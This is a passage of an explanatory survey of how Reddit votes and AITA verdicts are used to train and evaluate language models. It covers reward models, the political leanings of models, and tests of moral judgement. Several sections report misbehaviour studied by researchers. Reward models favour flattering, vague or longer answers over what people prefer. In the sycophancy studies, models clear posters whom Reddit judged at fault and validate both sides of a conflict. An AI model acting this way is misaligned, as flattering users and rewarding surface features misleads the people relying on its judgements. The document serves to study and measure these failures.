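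Reward models can learn shortcuts even without a subreddit's name. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more like lists. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of reward models trained on human preference data, but at −0.12 with people's own choices. Wang and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a model trained on Stack Exchange votes. Early in training, the model picked the reply voters preferred in about 82% of pairs where that reply was the longer one, but in only 57% of pairs where it was the shorter one. The second figure improved slowly as they added data, up to about 15 million pairs. KARMA's reward model was trained on about 360,000 comments, so it may well have learned such surface features too.

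Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, used the subreddit's name to try to make a model answer the same question differently for different communities. A question about immigration, for example, might get one answer for a liberal subreddit and another for a conservative one.

Kumar and colleagues collected 1,371,271 training pairs from 187 subreddits, following SHP's timing rule and the Stanford team's advice on score ratios and pairs per post. About half of the pairs came from subreddits about gender and sexuality. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, putting the subreddit's name in front of each question. For comparison, they trained another version without the names.

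They evaluated the answers by asking GPT-4 which of two would get more upvotes in the given subreddit. They also gave the model the name of a wrong subreddit, picked at random from the same subject, and compared the results with its normal answers. In a separate experiment, they trained reward models with and without subreddit names to see how much the names helped predict votes.

| Subject | Subreddits | Votes predicted correctly, without and with the name | Wins against the model trained without names | Wins of the right name against a wrong one |
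|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 11 | 65.7%, 66.0% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Science | 71 | 66.1%, 66.2% | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| History | 5 | 64.1%, 65.2% | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 63 | 63.4%, 64.2% | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 63.3%, 64.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% |

Subreddit names improved prediction by about a point at most. Both comments in a pair come from the same thread, so how freely a community upvotes doesn't help predict the winner. The name helps only if the better reply depends on the subreddit, which happened most in history, gender and politics. The name also helped less when the subreddit was clear from the question itself.

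Human judges also favored the model trained with names, though not by much. Three judges compared the two models' answers to each of 239 questions from eight subreddits. They chose the answer from the model trained with names 46.5% of the time and the other model's 37.1% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for the subreddit Conservative (50.6% to 27.6%), while results for the history subreddits were mixed. Kumar and colleagues couldn't recruit enough members of each community, so they looked for people who resembled the members and asked them to guess which answer would get more upvotes. Only 58% of these judges had used the subreddit at least occasionally. The judges flagged 14.2% of the answers from the model trained with names as gibberish or repetitive, compared with 18.8% for the other model, so part of its advantage may come from more fluent writing.

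KARMA and COMPO have different aims, so they don't contradict each other. Scott and Roberts wanted one model that behaves well in any conversation. Its users never name a community, so the reward model should ignore the subreddit. COMPO gives the model a community's name, and a good answer is one that community would upvote. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether tailoring made the answers less truthful or more toxic, and Scott and Roberts didn't ask anyone from Reddit to judge KARMA's replies. Kumar and colleagues also warn that a model tuned to a community's majority could reinforce its echo chamber and alienate members who disagree.

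### Do preferences learned in one subreddit hold in another?

COMPO works only because communities reward different things. To study some of these differences, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, trained a model to predict votes in 45 subreddits by weighing 19 qualities, such as politeness, humour and respect for tradition. It gave most weight to wordiness in AskHistorians, sarcasm in MaliciousCompliance and supportiveness in raisedbynarcissists. It picked the higher-scoring comment 84.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the votes. Any single quality explains little, though. In a human evaluation, the correlation between wordiness and votes in AskHistorians was just 0.12.

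Even within the same subreddits, the models were less accurate on newer comments. Li and colleagues trained their model on data from 2022, and its accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from January 2023. The accuracy of a simpler model with no information about posting times fell from 80.9% to 56.2%, not far above guessing.

Stanford's team warn that preferences learned in one subreddit predict votes poorly in an unrelated one, but they give no figure. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a competition on computer-generated humour, gives an idea of how large the drop can be. It trained a model on Reddit users' preferences between jokes. The model was right 83% of the time on Reddit, but only 52% and 51% of the time on two collections of humour judgements from elsewhere. By contrast, a model trained on one of those collections was right 72% of the time on Reddit. KARMA may also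 learn a narrow sense of humour, since it rewards whatever Reddit's voters find funny.

*Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) found a large drop in accuracy when a model trained on one subreddit was tested on a seemingly similar one. A model trained on AskMen predicted which posts there would become controversial with 65.6% accuracy. A model trained on AskWomen was only 55.8% accurate on AskMen, where guessing would give 50%. The study measured controversy rather than preference, but both depend on how a community votes.

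*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested how a model trained on Reddit votes about one subject answers questions about another. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on SHP's engineering comments and votes, then given cooking questions. A small OpenAI model judged whether its answer was more helpful than the comment that Reddit's voters had preferred. Llama's answers won 61.37% of the time before the training and 61.45% after it, so the engineering data hardly helped with cooking but seemed to do no damage.

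The answers did change in character. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model explained that they soak up fat that might otherwise smoke or catch fire. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers that didn't suit a cooking forum, the win rate fell to 57.62%. Training on cooking answers written by a larger AI model worked much better, with win rates of 75.52% from the original judge and 79.00% from the stricter one. The study tested transfer between only one pair of subreddits, in one direction.

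Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer. Their reward models trained on votes from Stack Overflow (about programming) or from Stack Exchange's smaller sites did about as well on general tests of chatbot answers as the one trained on its mathematics site, and they conclude that preferences are largely independent of subject. This is compatible with Stanford's warning, because a reward model can learn from votes on programming that a complete and correct answer beats a careless one, which helps on most subjects, and still be unable to predict which cooking tip will get the most upvotes. Their votes also all came from the Stack Exchange network, which, unlike Reddit, has a common idea of what an answer should look like.

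If preferences only partly carry over, developers can choose a subreddit close to their task. *LitBench* (2025) does this for fiction, with a dataset for training and testing reward models that judge creative writing. Its labels come from upvotes in WritingPrompts, where users have posted more than a million stories in response to one another's ideas.

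## Do models take on the opinions of the people who write on Reddit?

Researchers have to test models to find out whether they take on Reddit users' opinions, because similar facts about those users can lead one person to expect a progressive model and another to expect a misogynistic one. A popular explanation for left-leaning chatbots is that Reddit's users are young, educated and left-leaning, and that models trained on their writing adopt their opinions. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made an early argument of this kind in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* but reached a different conclusion. They noted that OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit, and that 67% of American Reddit users in Pew's 2016 survey were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. They also considered who gets harassed off websites and what developers filter out, and concluded that web text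 over-represents dominant views, including white supremacist and misogynistic ones. They didn't describe Reddit's users as left-leaning.

The popular explanation, that models get their opinions from Reddit's writers, depends on several conditions. Those writers must hold different opinions from the target population and express them in the text that developers use. A model must learn those opinions from the text and retain them through later training. Reddit must also be the source of the opinions in the finished model, rather than other text or training that could have produced them.

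Evidence about political leanings on Reddit is mostly about its visitors, who lean Democratic in the United States, and much less about the people who write there. Even a forum with a clear majority opinion contains arguments against it. In *Evidence of Demographic rather than Ideological Segregation in News Discussion on Reddit*, Monti, Starnini and colleagues (2023) studied replies in the subreddit r/news from 2016 to 2020. Left-leaning and right-leaning users replied to each other more often than expected by chance, and to their own side less often. Training data from these threads therefore includes both sides. The study can't show how large each side was, because it defined them as the top and bottom quarters of users on a scale of political leaning, which makes them equal in size.

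### Training on partisan subreddits

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the closest thing to a causal test of whether models pick up opinions from Reddit. They took two pretrained models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and continued pretraining them on text with a known political leaning. They made six collections of about the same size: left-leaning, right-leaning and centre text from Reddit, and the same three from news sites. For Reddit, they used existing lists of left-leaning and right-leaning subreddits, and took the centre text from subreddits that weren't about politics. They also removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful.

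The researchers measured each model's politics with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. It gives an economic score (left to right) and a social score (liberal to conservative), each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills gaps in sentences, so they had it complete "I … with this statement" and compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model judged whether the reply agreed.

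Partisan text generally moved the models in the direction of its own leaning, left or right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news. The 1.60 is presumably not a plain average of the sizes of the three Reddit shifts, since they would then total only 4.80 points, and the left-leaning text alone moved the score by 6.00. News had the larger effect on the economic score, at 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes of the scale.

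Feng and colleagues then trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy barely changed for hate speech (88.7% for the original model, 88.8% after left-leaning Reddit text and 88.3% after right-leaning Reddit text). It fell a little more for misinformation, from 88.8% to 87.8% and 86.0%. The scores for hate speech against particular groups differed more:

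| Target of the hate speech | Left Reddit | Right Reddit | Left news | Right news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.84 | 88.03 | 89.93 | 88.81 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 89.96 | 88.43 | 90.19 | 88.91 |
| Women | 87.42 | 86.03 | 86.81 | 86.44 |
| Men | 86.20 | 83.69 | 85.63 | 86.93 |
| White people | 85.13 | 86.86 | 86.22 | 86.35 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. The Reddit results fit this conclusion for white people but not for men, because the model trained on right-leaning subreddits was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men. On misinformation, left-leaning models caught more false claims from right-leaning outlets and missed more from outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, while right-leaning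 models did the opposite.

The experiment shows that political text from Reddit can change a model's answers. But it compared left-leaning subreddits with right-leaning ones, while the popular explanation is about Reddit as a whole. Reddit as a whole includes both kinds, along with a great deal about games and cooking. RoBERTa and GPT-2 are also tiny by 2026 standards, and neither went through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

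Later research has made the size of the shifts harder to interpret. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. Across 2,693 completed tests, fine-tuning often changed the scores significantly, but political text did so no more reliably than neutral text. Llama 3's social score, for example, changed on all four neutral datasets and on three of the four political ones. The earlier experiment still stands, because a mere side effect of training wouldn't move models left after left-leaning text and right after right-leaning text. But a change in a model's score after training on Reddit doesn't by itself show that the model has absorbed Reddit users' opinions.

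The test is also noisy. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out its secret scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers. From their figures, random answers would give scores with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic scale and 1.2 on the social scale. The average economic shifts of 0.61 and 0.90 are small compared with that spread, but RoBERTa's 6-point social shift is far too large to dismiss as noise. They also tested eight models in 14 languages with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the scores depended heavily on the instructions, the language and the answer format. A model that ignores the statements altogether can also score near the centre.

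They also revisited hate speech detection, this time by instructing models to adopt a political persona. The persona mattered less than the model's size and the group under attack, and its politics had no simple relationship to the model's mistakes. This qualifies the 2023 result but is not a replication of it, because telling a model to play a role is different from training it on partisan text.

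### Comparing a model's answers with survey answers

Opinion polls offer a better comparison because they show how groups of people answered the same questions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American surveys. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it, both in the whole sample and in 60 demographic groups.

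Their measure takes into account that some answers are closer together than others. Imagine each group's answers as piles of sand on a row of options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". The distance $W$ between two sets of answers is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where moving the whole heap by one option costs 1. With $N$ options, the greatest possible distance is $N-1$, so the alignment on one question is

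$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

and the overall score is the average across questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose 40% of a group answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always answers "a great deal" gives the group's most common answer. To match the group, 30% of its answers must move one option, 20% two options and 10% three, so $W = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1$ and the alignment is $1 - 1/3 \approx 0.67$. A model that picks each of the four options equally often has $W = 0.5$ and an alignment of about 0.83. The second model scores higher because its answers are spread across the options, as the group's are.

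The actual scores have a similar pattern. Ada and davinci are base models, which had only been through pretraining, while OpenAI also trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback:

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
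| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models' opinions best matched those of moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI chose web pages for the GPT-3 family, which includes ada and davinci, partly by their similarity to pages linked on Reddit. If Reddit's influence on pretraining made models liberal and affluent in outlook, as is popularly thought, these two base models should show it. But only OpenAI's models with further training leaned towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models, so human feedback doesn't always have this effect.

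The base models' results may partly reflect guessing. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers will seem closest to the most divided group, whatever text it was trained on. Text-davinci-003, by contrast, often gave more than 99% of the probability to one answer. For instance, it put over 99% on approving of Joe Biden, a higher approval rate than any large group of Democrats would give. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as close to a caricature of liberal opinion. The models were also inconsistent across topics, and text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion.

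Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the same approach to reward models, which are more directly relevant to preference data. The study covered seven open reward models and used 493 of the Pew questions, again with 60 groups. A reward model doesn't choose an answer, so Elle had each model score every possible answer and converted the scores $r$ into shares:

$$P(\text{answer } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

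If three answers get rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then compared these shares with the survey answers and ranked the groups by how well each model matched them.

The models best matched Southerners with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well, while people at the political extremes and in some religious groups ranked poorly. The best-matched groups are very different from young graduates on Reddit. The rankings were broadly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical orders). The correlation was highest for income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80), but lower for education (0.42), so the finding about less educated people is less secure than the one about income. Here too, a reward model that gives all the answers similar scores will seem closest to groups whose members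 disagree with one another, which could help to explain the similar rankings.

Alignment depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations and feedback from people in many countries, reward models' alignment with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Elle didn't compare models trained on Reddit votes with models trained on other preferences. Elle also collected most of the results in the third quarter of 2024, so they are weak evidence about the latest reward models.

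Telling a model whose opinions to represent has had limited success. Elle tried a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question with the group's answer filled in. The effects were statistically significant but small (0.064 to 0.148), and most models matched the target groups better without the prompts. Santurkar and colleagues had tried the same three kinds of prompt on language models. Most of those models came somewhat closer to the target group, but they still matched some groups better than others.

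### Tracing opinions back to training data

Surveys can show whose opinions a model's answers resemble, but not why. Since developers began publishing their training data, researchers have been able to compare a model's opinions with the text it learned from.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) sampled documents from six open datasets used for the Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia models. Only about 5% of documents in the pretraining and midtraining datasets had a clear political leaning, but among those there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Olmo 3's post-training data was less political, but its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was higher, at about 6.3 to 1 in the examples the model was trained to imitate and 4.5 to 1 in its preference data.

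They then compared the positions in the data with the models' positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. The correlation averaged 0.88, and Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction before its later training. This is good evidence that models resemble their data, but it doesn't show which data mattered. The four pretraining and midtraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's opinions would match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as the ones it was trained on.

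Olmo 3's midtraining data, which includes flashcards based on Reddit threads, is the only one of the six datasets with a known amount of Reddit material. It also had the lowest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. Rewriting threads as flashcards probably removes most of the opinions, though, so the low ratio isn't evidence that Reddit makes data more balanced. The news articles in the data are a more useful clue. When Ceron and colleagues classified them by the known leaning of the outlet, left-leaning outlets again supplied more articles than right-leaning ones in all three datasets they checked. A model could therefore learn a left-leaning position from professional journalism without being trained on any Reddit comments.

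*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with those of survey respondents and those in training data. The researchers searched five training datasets for documents about each case and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. Two versions of an earlier Olmo model correlated with their own pretraining data at 0.57 and 0.63, and significantly less with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. But Llama 3 70B correlated with Democrats about as well as with its presumed training data, and the multilingual model BLOOMZ didn't correlate significantly with any of its data.

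GPT-4o also matched three of the datasets better than it matched people. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training data, which may include much of the same text or only similar text. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with the data from later training, whereas Ceron and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 for Olmo 3. The studies used different models and issues, so it is unclear how much the later data contributes.

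A reward model also inherits values from its pretraining, whoever supplies the preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. One built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 54 wordings of the question, Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships.

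To check the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting models on identical preference pairs. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs, and in two models that other researchers had trained with a different method, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs. A reward model trained on Reddit votes will therefore reflect both the voters' preferences and the starting model's. This includes KARMA's reward model, which began as a Llama model. Christian and colleagues didn't identify which pretraining text led one model to favor freedom and the other love.

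Later training can also hide what a model learned earlier. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared a base model with the version trained to follow instructions. The researchers pushed both models' internal activity in a direction associated with progressive advocacy. On political prompts, the base model began to write progressive advocacy, while the instruction-trained model kept producing balanced text. Their measure of internal partisanship moved by the same amount in both models, but their formula guarantees this, so it isn't separate evidence that the original leaning survived. The experiment still shows that a model's written answers can be a poor guide to what it absorbed in pretraining. Later training can also push opinions further left. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that instruction-trained models generally leaned further left than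 others, though the Political Compass Test exaggerated the leaning of some, including GPT-3.5.

### How to isolate Reddit's share

A model whose opinions match those of young graduates could have learned them from Reddit's writers, from the workers who rated answers during its training, from news sites or from company rules about how to answer. OpenAI reported that the raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, were mostly young and had college degrees, and almost none were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the opinions of the models they tested resembled those of the raters, but didn't conclude that the raters were the cause, because OpenAI hadn't released the data behind the models. The same caution should apply to a resemblance to Reddit's writers.

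To measure Reddit's share, researchers could pretrain two identical models from scratch, one with Reddit discussions and one with the same amount of other text in their place. If $O$ is a model's average answer to a survey question, the effect is

$$O_{\text{with Reddit}} - O_{\text{with substitute}}$$

The result of replacing Reddit in a model's training data depends on the replacement text. Using news would measure the difference between Reddit and journalism, so text from other forums on the same subjects is probably the fairest choice. Other people wrote the web pages that Reddit's users linked to, so a separate pair of models should differ only in whether their data includes those pages. Researchers would need to train each version several times, to show how much the answers vary by chance, and ask each question in many wordings. They could then give all the models the same later training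 and check whether any difference remained.

Researchers should test the effect of votes in a separate experiment. They could take existing pairs of Reddit comments, ask a representative sample of adults which comment in each pair they prefer, and train two reward models from the same starting point, one on the votes and one on the adults' answers. Since the comments would be identical, any consistent difference between the models would come from the labels. That difference would still include the effects of timing and herding on the votes, so researchers should also train a third reward model on the choices of Reddit users who compare the same pairs without seeing the scores.

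None of these studies ran either experiment. Xu and colleagues note that pretraining from scratch is expensive, so most researchers continue training an existing model or look for correlations. But a small model would be enough for a first answer, and the experiment with votes needs no pretraining.

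## Can Reddit's moral verdicts teach or test moral judgement?

Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole (AITA) state their judgement in a fixed code, whereas on most subreddits researchers have to guess why people voted as they did. The photographer Marc Beaulac started the subreddit in 2013 after an argument with female colleagues about the office temperature. It had 24.5 million members in August 2026. People describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters answer YTA ("you're the asshole"), NTA ("not the asshole", meaning that the other person was in the wrong), ESH ("everyone sucks here"), NAH ("no assholes here") or INFO (more information needed). Other users vote on these comments, and the verdict in the highest-scoring one becomes official.

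### From a quarrel to a label

Suppose a man writes that he skipped his sister's birthday dinner because she hadn't invited his new girlfriend. Of the 200 commenters who give a verdict, 90 say NTA, 70 YTA, 25 ESH and 15 NAH. The highest score goes to an early and funny comment that says YTA. Researchers could label this post in at least four ways:

| Method | Label |
|---|---|
| Verdict of the top comment | At fault (YTA) |
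| Most common verdict | Not at fault (NTA) |
| Verdicts folded into two sides | Not at fault, by 105 to 95 |
| Share of each verdict | 45% NTA, 35% YTA, 12.5% ESH, 7.5% NAH |

In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), Chen, Shin and colleagues group verdicts into two sides, counting YTA and ESH against the poster and NTA and NAH in their favour. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) does the same. This hides what commenters thought of the sister, because it groups the 25 who blamed both her and the man with the 70 who blamed only him.

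Keeping only the winning verdict hides much more. Under the logarithmic penalty used for preference pairs, a model scores best when the probability it gives a verdict equals the share of people who chose it. In the folded shares, 52.5% of commenters think the man was not at fault, so the model should treat the case as nearly even. If the label records only the winning side, that share becomes 100%, and the penalty keeps falling as the model approaches certainty. The model then learns that the man was clearly in the right, unless similar stories got the opposite verdict. If the label comes from the top comment instead, it learns that he was clearly in the wrong.

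The top comment's score is vulnerable to the herding found in other Reddit votes, but the shares don't reflect 200 independent opinions either, because people can read earlier verdicts before writing their own. Chen and colleagues tested how seeing other people's verdicts affects judgement. They asked 2,159 participants to judge two AITA dilemmas each, from a set of 135, and then to judge them again. In the control group, 5.3% of judgements weakened, meaning that the person changed sides or became less confident. Among participants who, before judging again, saw the percentage of AITA commenters on each side but none of their arguments, 15.9% of judgements weakened. In the fitted model, the odds of weakening were about 15 times as high when 80% of commenters disagreed with the participant as when 20% did.

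### What came from Reddit and what came from paid workers

Four well-known resources draw on these posts. *Scruples* (2020) is a collection of real-life stories with the community's judgements. Social Chemistry 101, which Forbes and colleagues published in the same year, contains everyday social rules. ETHICS, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a set of tests of moral knowledge, some with long scenarios. Delphi, by Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, is a model that answers moral questions. All four have a reputation for taking their morals from Reddit, but paid workers supplied many of the judgements:

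| Resource | From Reddit | From paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| *Scruples*, anecdotes | AITA posts and commenters' verdicts | No verdicts |
| *Scruples*, dilemmas | Short descriptions of actions in the posts | Which of two actions is less ethical |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Titles of posts from AITA and a subreddit for confessions | The rules and the ratings of them |
| ETHICS, long scenarios | AITA posts and verdicts | No verdicts (workers wrote the separate short scenarios) |
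| Delphi | Many of the situations, through earlier datasets | The judgements it learned |

*Scruples* contains 32,766 anecdotes dating from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 judgements. It records how many commenters gave each verdict, so a developer can train a model on the division of opinion. But the median anecdote has only eight judgements. If a community is evenly divided, eight randomly chosen members will split 6 to 2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time. For a typical anecdote, the recorded split is therefore only a rough guide to how divided the community was.

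Hendrycks and colleagues took the opposite approach to disagreement in ETHICS, keeping only posts with nearly unanimous verdicts. This makes the labels more reliable, but it would exclude the birthday dinner, and a high score on the test doesn't show how a model handles cases that divide people.

Social Chemistry 101 has about 104,000 situations. Roughly 60% are titles from the two subreddits, and the rest come from a newspaper advice column and a collection of short stories. Workers wrote rules for each situation, such as "it's rude to be late", and then rated the rules, for instance on how many people would agree. Reddit's users influenced which topics the rules cover, but the dataset doesn't include their verdicts.

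Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on about 1.7 million judgements that they compiled from these and other datasets. In October 2021 they released it on a website where anyone could type in an action and receive a verdict. Visitors soon got offensive answers, including one that ranked being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. In a response to the paper, Talat and colleagues objected to the project itself. They argued that averaging people's reactions to short descriptions doesn't produce ethics, and that having a machine answer "it's wrong" gives the result unwarranted authority.

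Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype that described the judgements people tended to make and was not meant to give advice. They added warnings to the website. They also argued that AI systems were already making choices with moral consequences, so researchers had to study how to teach them norms. They answered the complaint that Delphi had learned its morals from Reddit by saying that only the situations came from there, and that workers they had screened made the judgements. This is a fair correction about the labels, but it doesn't answer Talat and colleagues, whose objection applies equally to the workers.

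### Do models reach the same verdicts as Reddit?

Since then, researchers have used AITA more to test models than to teach them. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023. They chose posts that were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Each model read the post and the subreddit's definitions of the five verdicts, then chose one and explained it. The researchers took the top comment as Reddit's verdict.

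They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Correcting for chance matters because most posts get the same verdict, NTA ("not the asshole"). A program that always answered NTA would match Reddit on 76.4% of the posts, but its alpha would be about −0.1.

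| Judge | NTA | YTA | Alpha with Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's top comments | 76.4% | 17% | |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 0.34 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | −0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 |

GPT-4 gave almost the same proportion of NTA verdicts as Reddit, but often to different posts. Chance variation in its answers doesn't explain this, because its verdicts matched each other much more closely when it was given the same posts again (0.85). The models matched Reddit's verdicts better as a group than individually. The more models chose NTA for a post, the larger the share of commenters who had also chosen it.

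Some of the disagreement comes from the word "asshole". Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that Mistral took it literally and judged whether anyone deserved the insult, whereas on AITA it just means the person at fault. Other disagreements seem to be failures to understand the story. In one post, an 18-year-old with social anxiety asked her sister to buy her emergency contraception, and the sister told her to do it herself. Reddit's top commenter blamed the sister who refused (YTA), because the risk of pregnancy made this a terrible moment for a lesson in confidence. Most of the models addressed only whether the 18-year-old should face her fears, and between them they gave four different verdicts.

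All seven models are long out of date. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, a more recent comparison by Russo, Nozza and colleagues, uses 1,618 real dilemmas and keeps the full distribution of human judgements. Models reproduced those judgements only where people largely agreed. A test that keeps only the winning verdict can't detect this weakness, because it treats a 52% majority the same as a 98% one.

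### Testing whether models flatter the user

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used AITA to test language models for sycophancy, meaning that they protect the user's self-image too much. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The top comment was YTA, because visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's verdict was NTA, and its response praised the poster's intention to clean up. On 2,000 posts that Reddit had labelled YTA, the eight models tested cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average, with a range from 18% to 65%.

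A model that disagrees with Reddit may be flattering the user or may just have different moral standards. In the conference version of *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore added a test that doesn't depend on Reddit being right. They took posts with an NTA verdict, used GPT-4o to select those where the other person was clearly in the wrong, and had it rewrite each story from that person's side. This gave them 1,591 pairs. A model had to answer only YTA or NTA to each story, and it counted as morally sycophantic if it answered NTA to both. On average, the 11 models did this for 48% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate at 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22%, GPT-4o at 40%, and the seven open models at between 49% and 68%.

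Cheng and colleagues assume that people would side with only one of the two parties, but they didn't ask anyone to judge the rewritten stories. Someone who reads only the wrongdoer's account might well believe it. Answering NTA to both may also reflect leniency. A model that answered NTA to 80% of all stories, whoever told them, would clear both sides in about 64% of pairs. The test also allows only two answers, which excludes NAH, a normal way to clear both people on Reddit.

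One of their experiments suggests that flattery isn't the whole explanation. They rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer the person being judged. GPT-4o's score fell only from 40% to 35%, and the score of Llama's 70-billion-parameter model rose from 67% to 68%. The models did become less comforting. GPT-4o offered emotional validation to both sides in 29% of pairs, down from 69%. The models may be believing whichever account they read, which would also make them poor judges but isn't quite the same as flattery.

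The rewriting also introduces errors. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it was still substantial, so poor rewriting accounts for only part of the effect. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applies the test to four newer models from that year, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare their answers in the chat interface with those they give to developers' programs.

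Cheng and colleagues also compared the wording of models' answers with that of the top comments on 2,000 posts with a YTA verdict. They looked at whether an answer validated the user's feelings, avoided clear guidance, or accepted the user's framing of the problem. On average, models did these things 46 percentage points more often than the commenters.

The same human answers can be used for training. Cheng and colleagues paired two model answers to each question, one affirming the user and one not, and labelled the one that matched the human response as preferred. The questions came from AITA, general advice and statements on the subreddit Advice, where they assumed that people wouldn't affirm the user. Before training, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model was 58 points more validating than people on AITA posts, and training reduced this gap to about 21 points. The gap in indirectness fell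 from 75 points to 11, but the gap in accepting the user's framing fell only from 35 to 29. The test posts came from the same sources as the training posts, so the results show that a model can learn AITA's directness, but not that its moral judgement improves in general.

### Would other people give the same verdicts?

A YTA verdict reflects a conflict that somebody chose to post, one person's account of it, and the opinions of whoever answered. Any of these could make the verdict differ from the one a target population would give.

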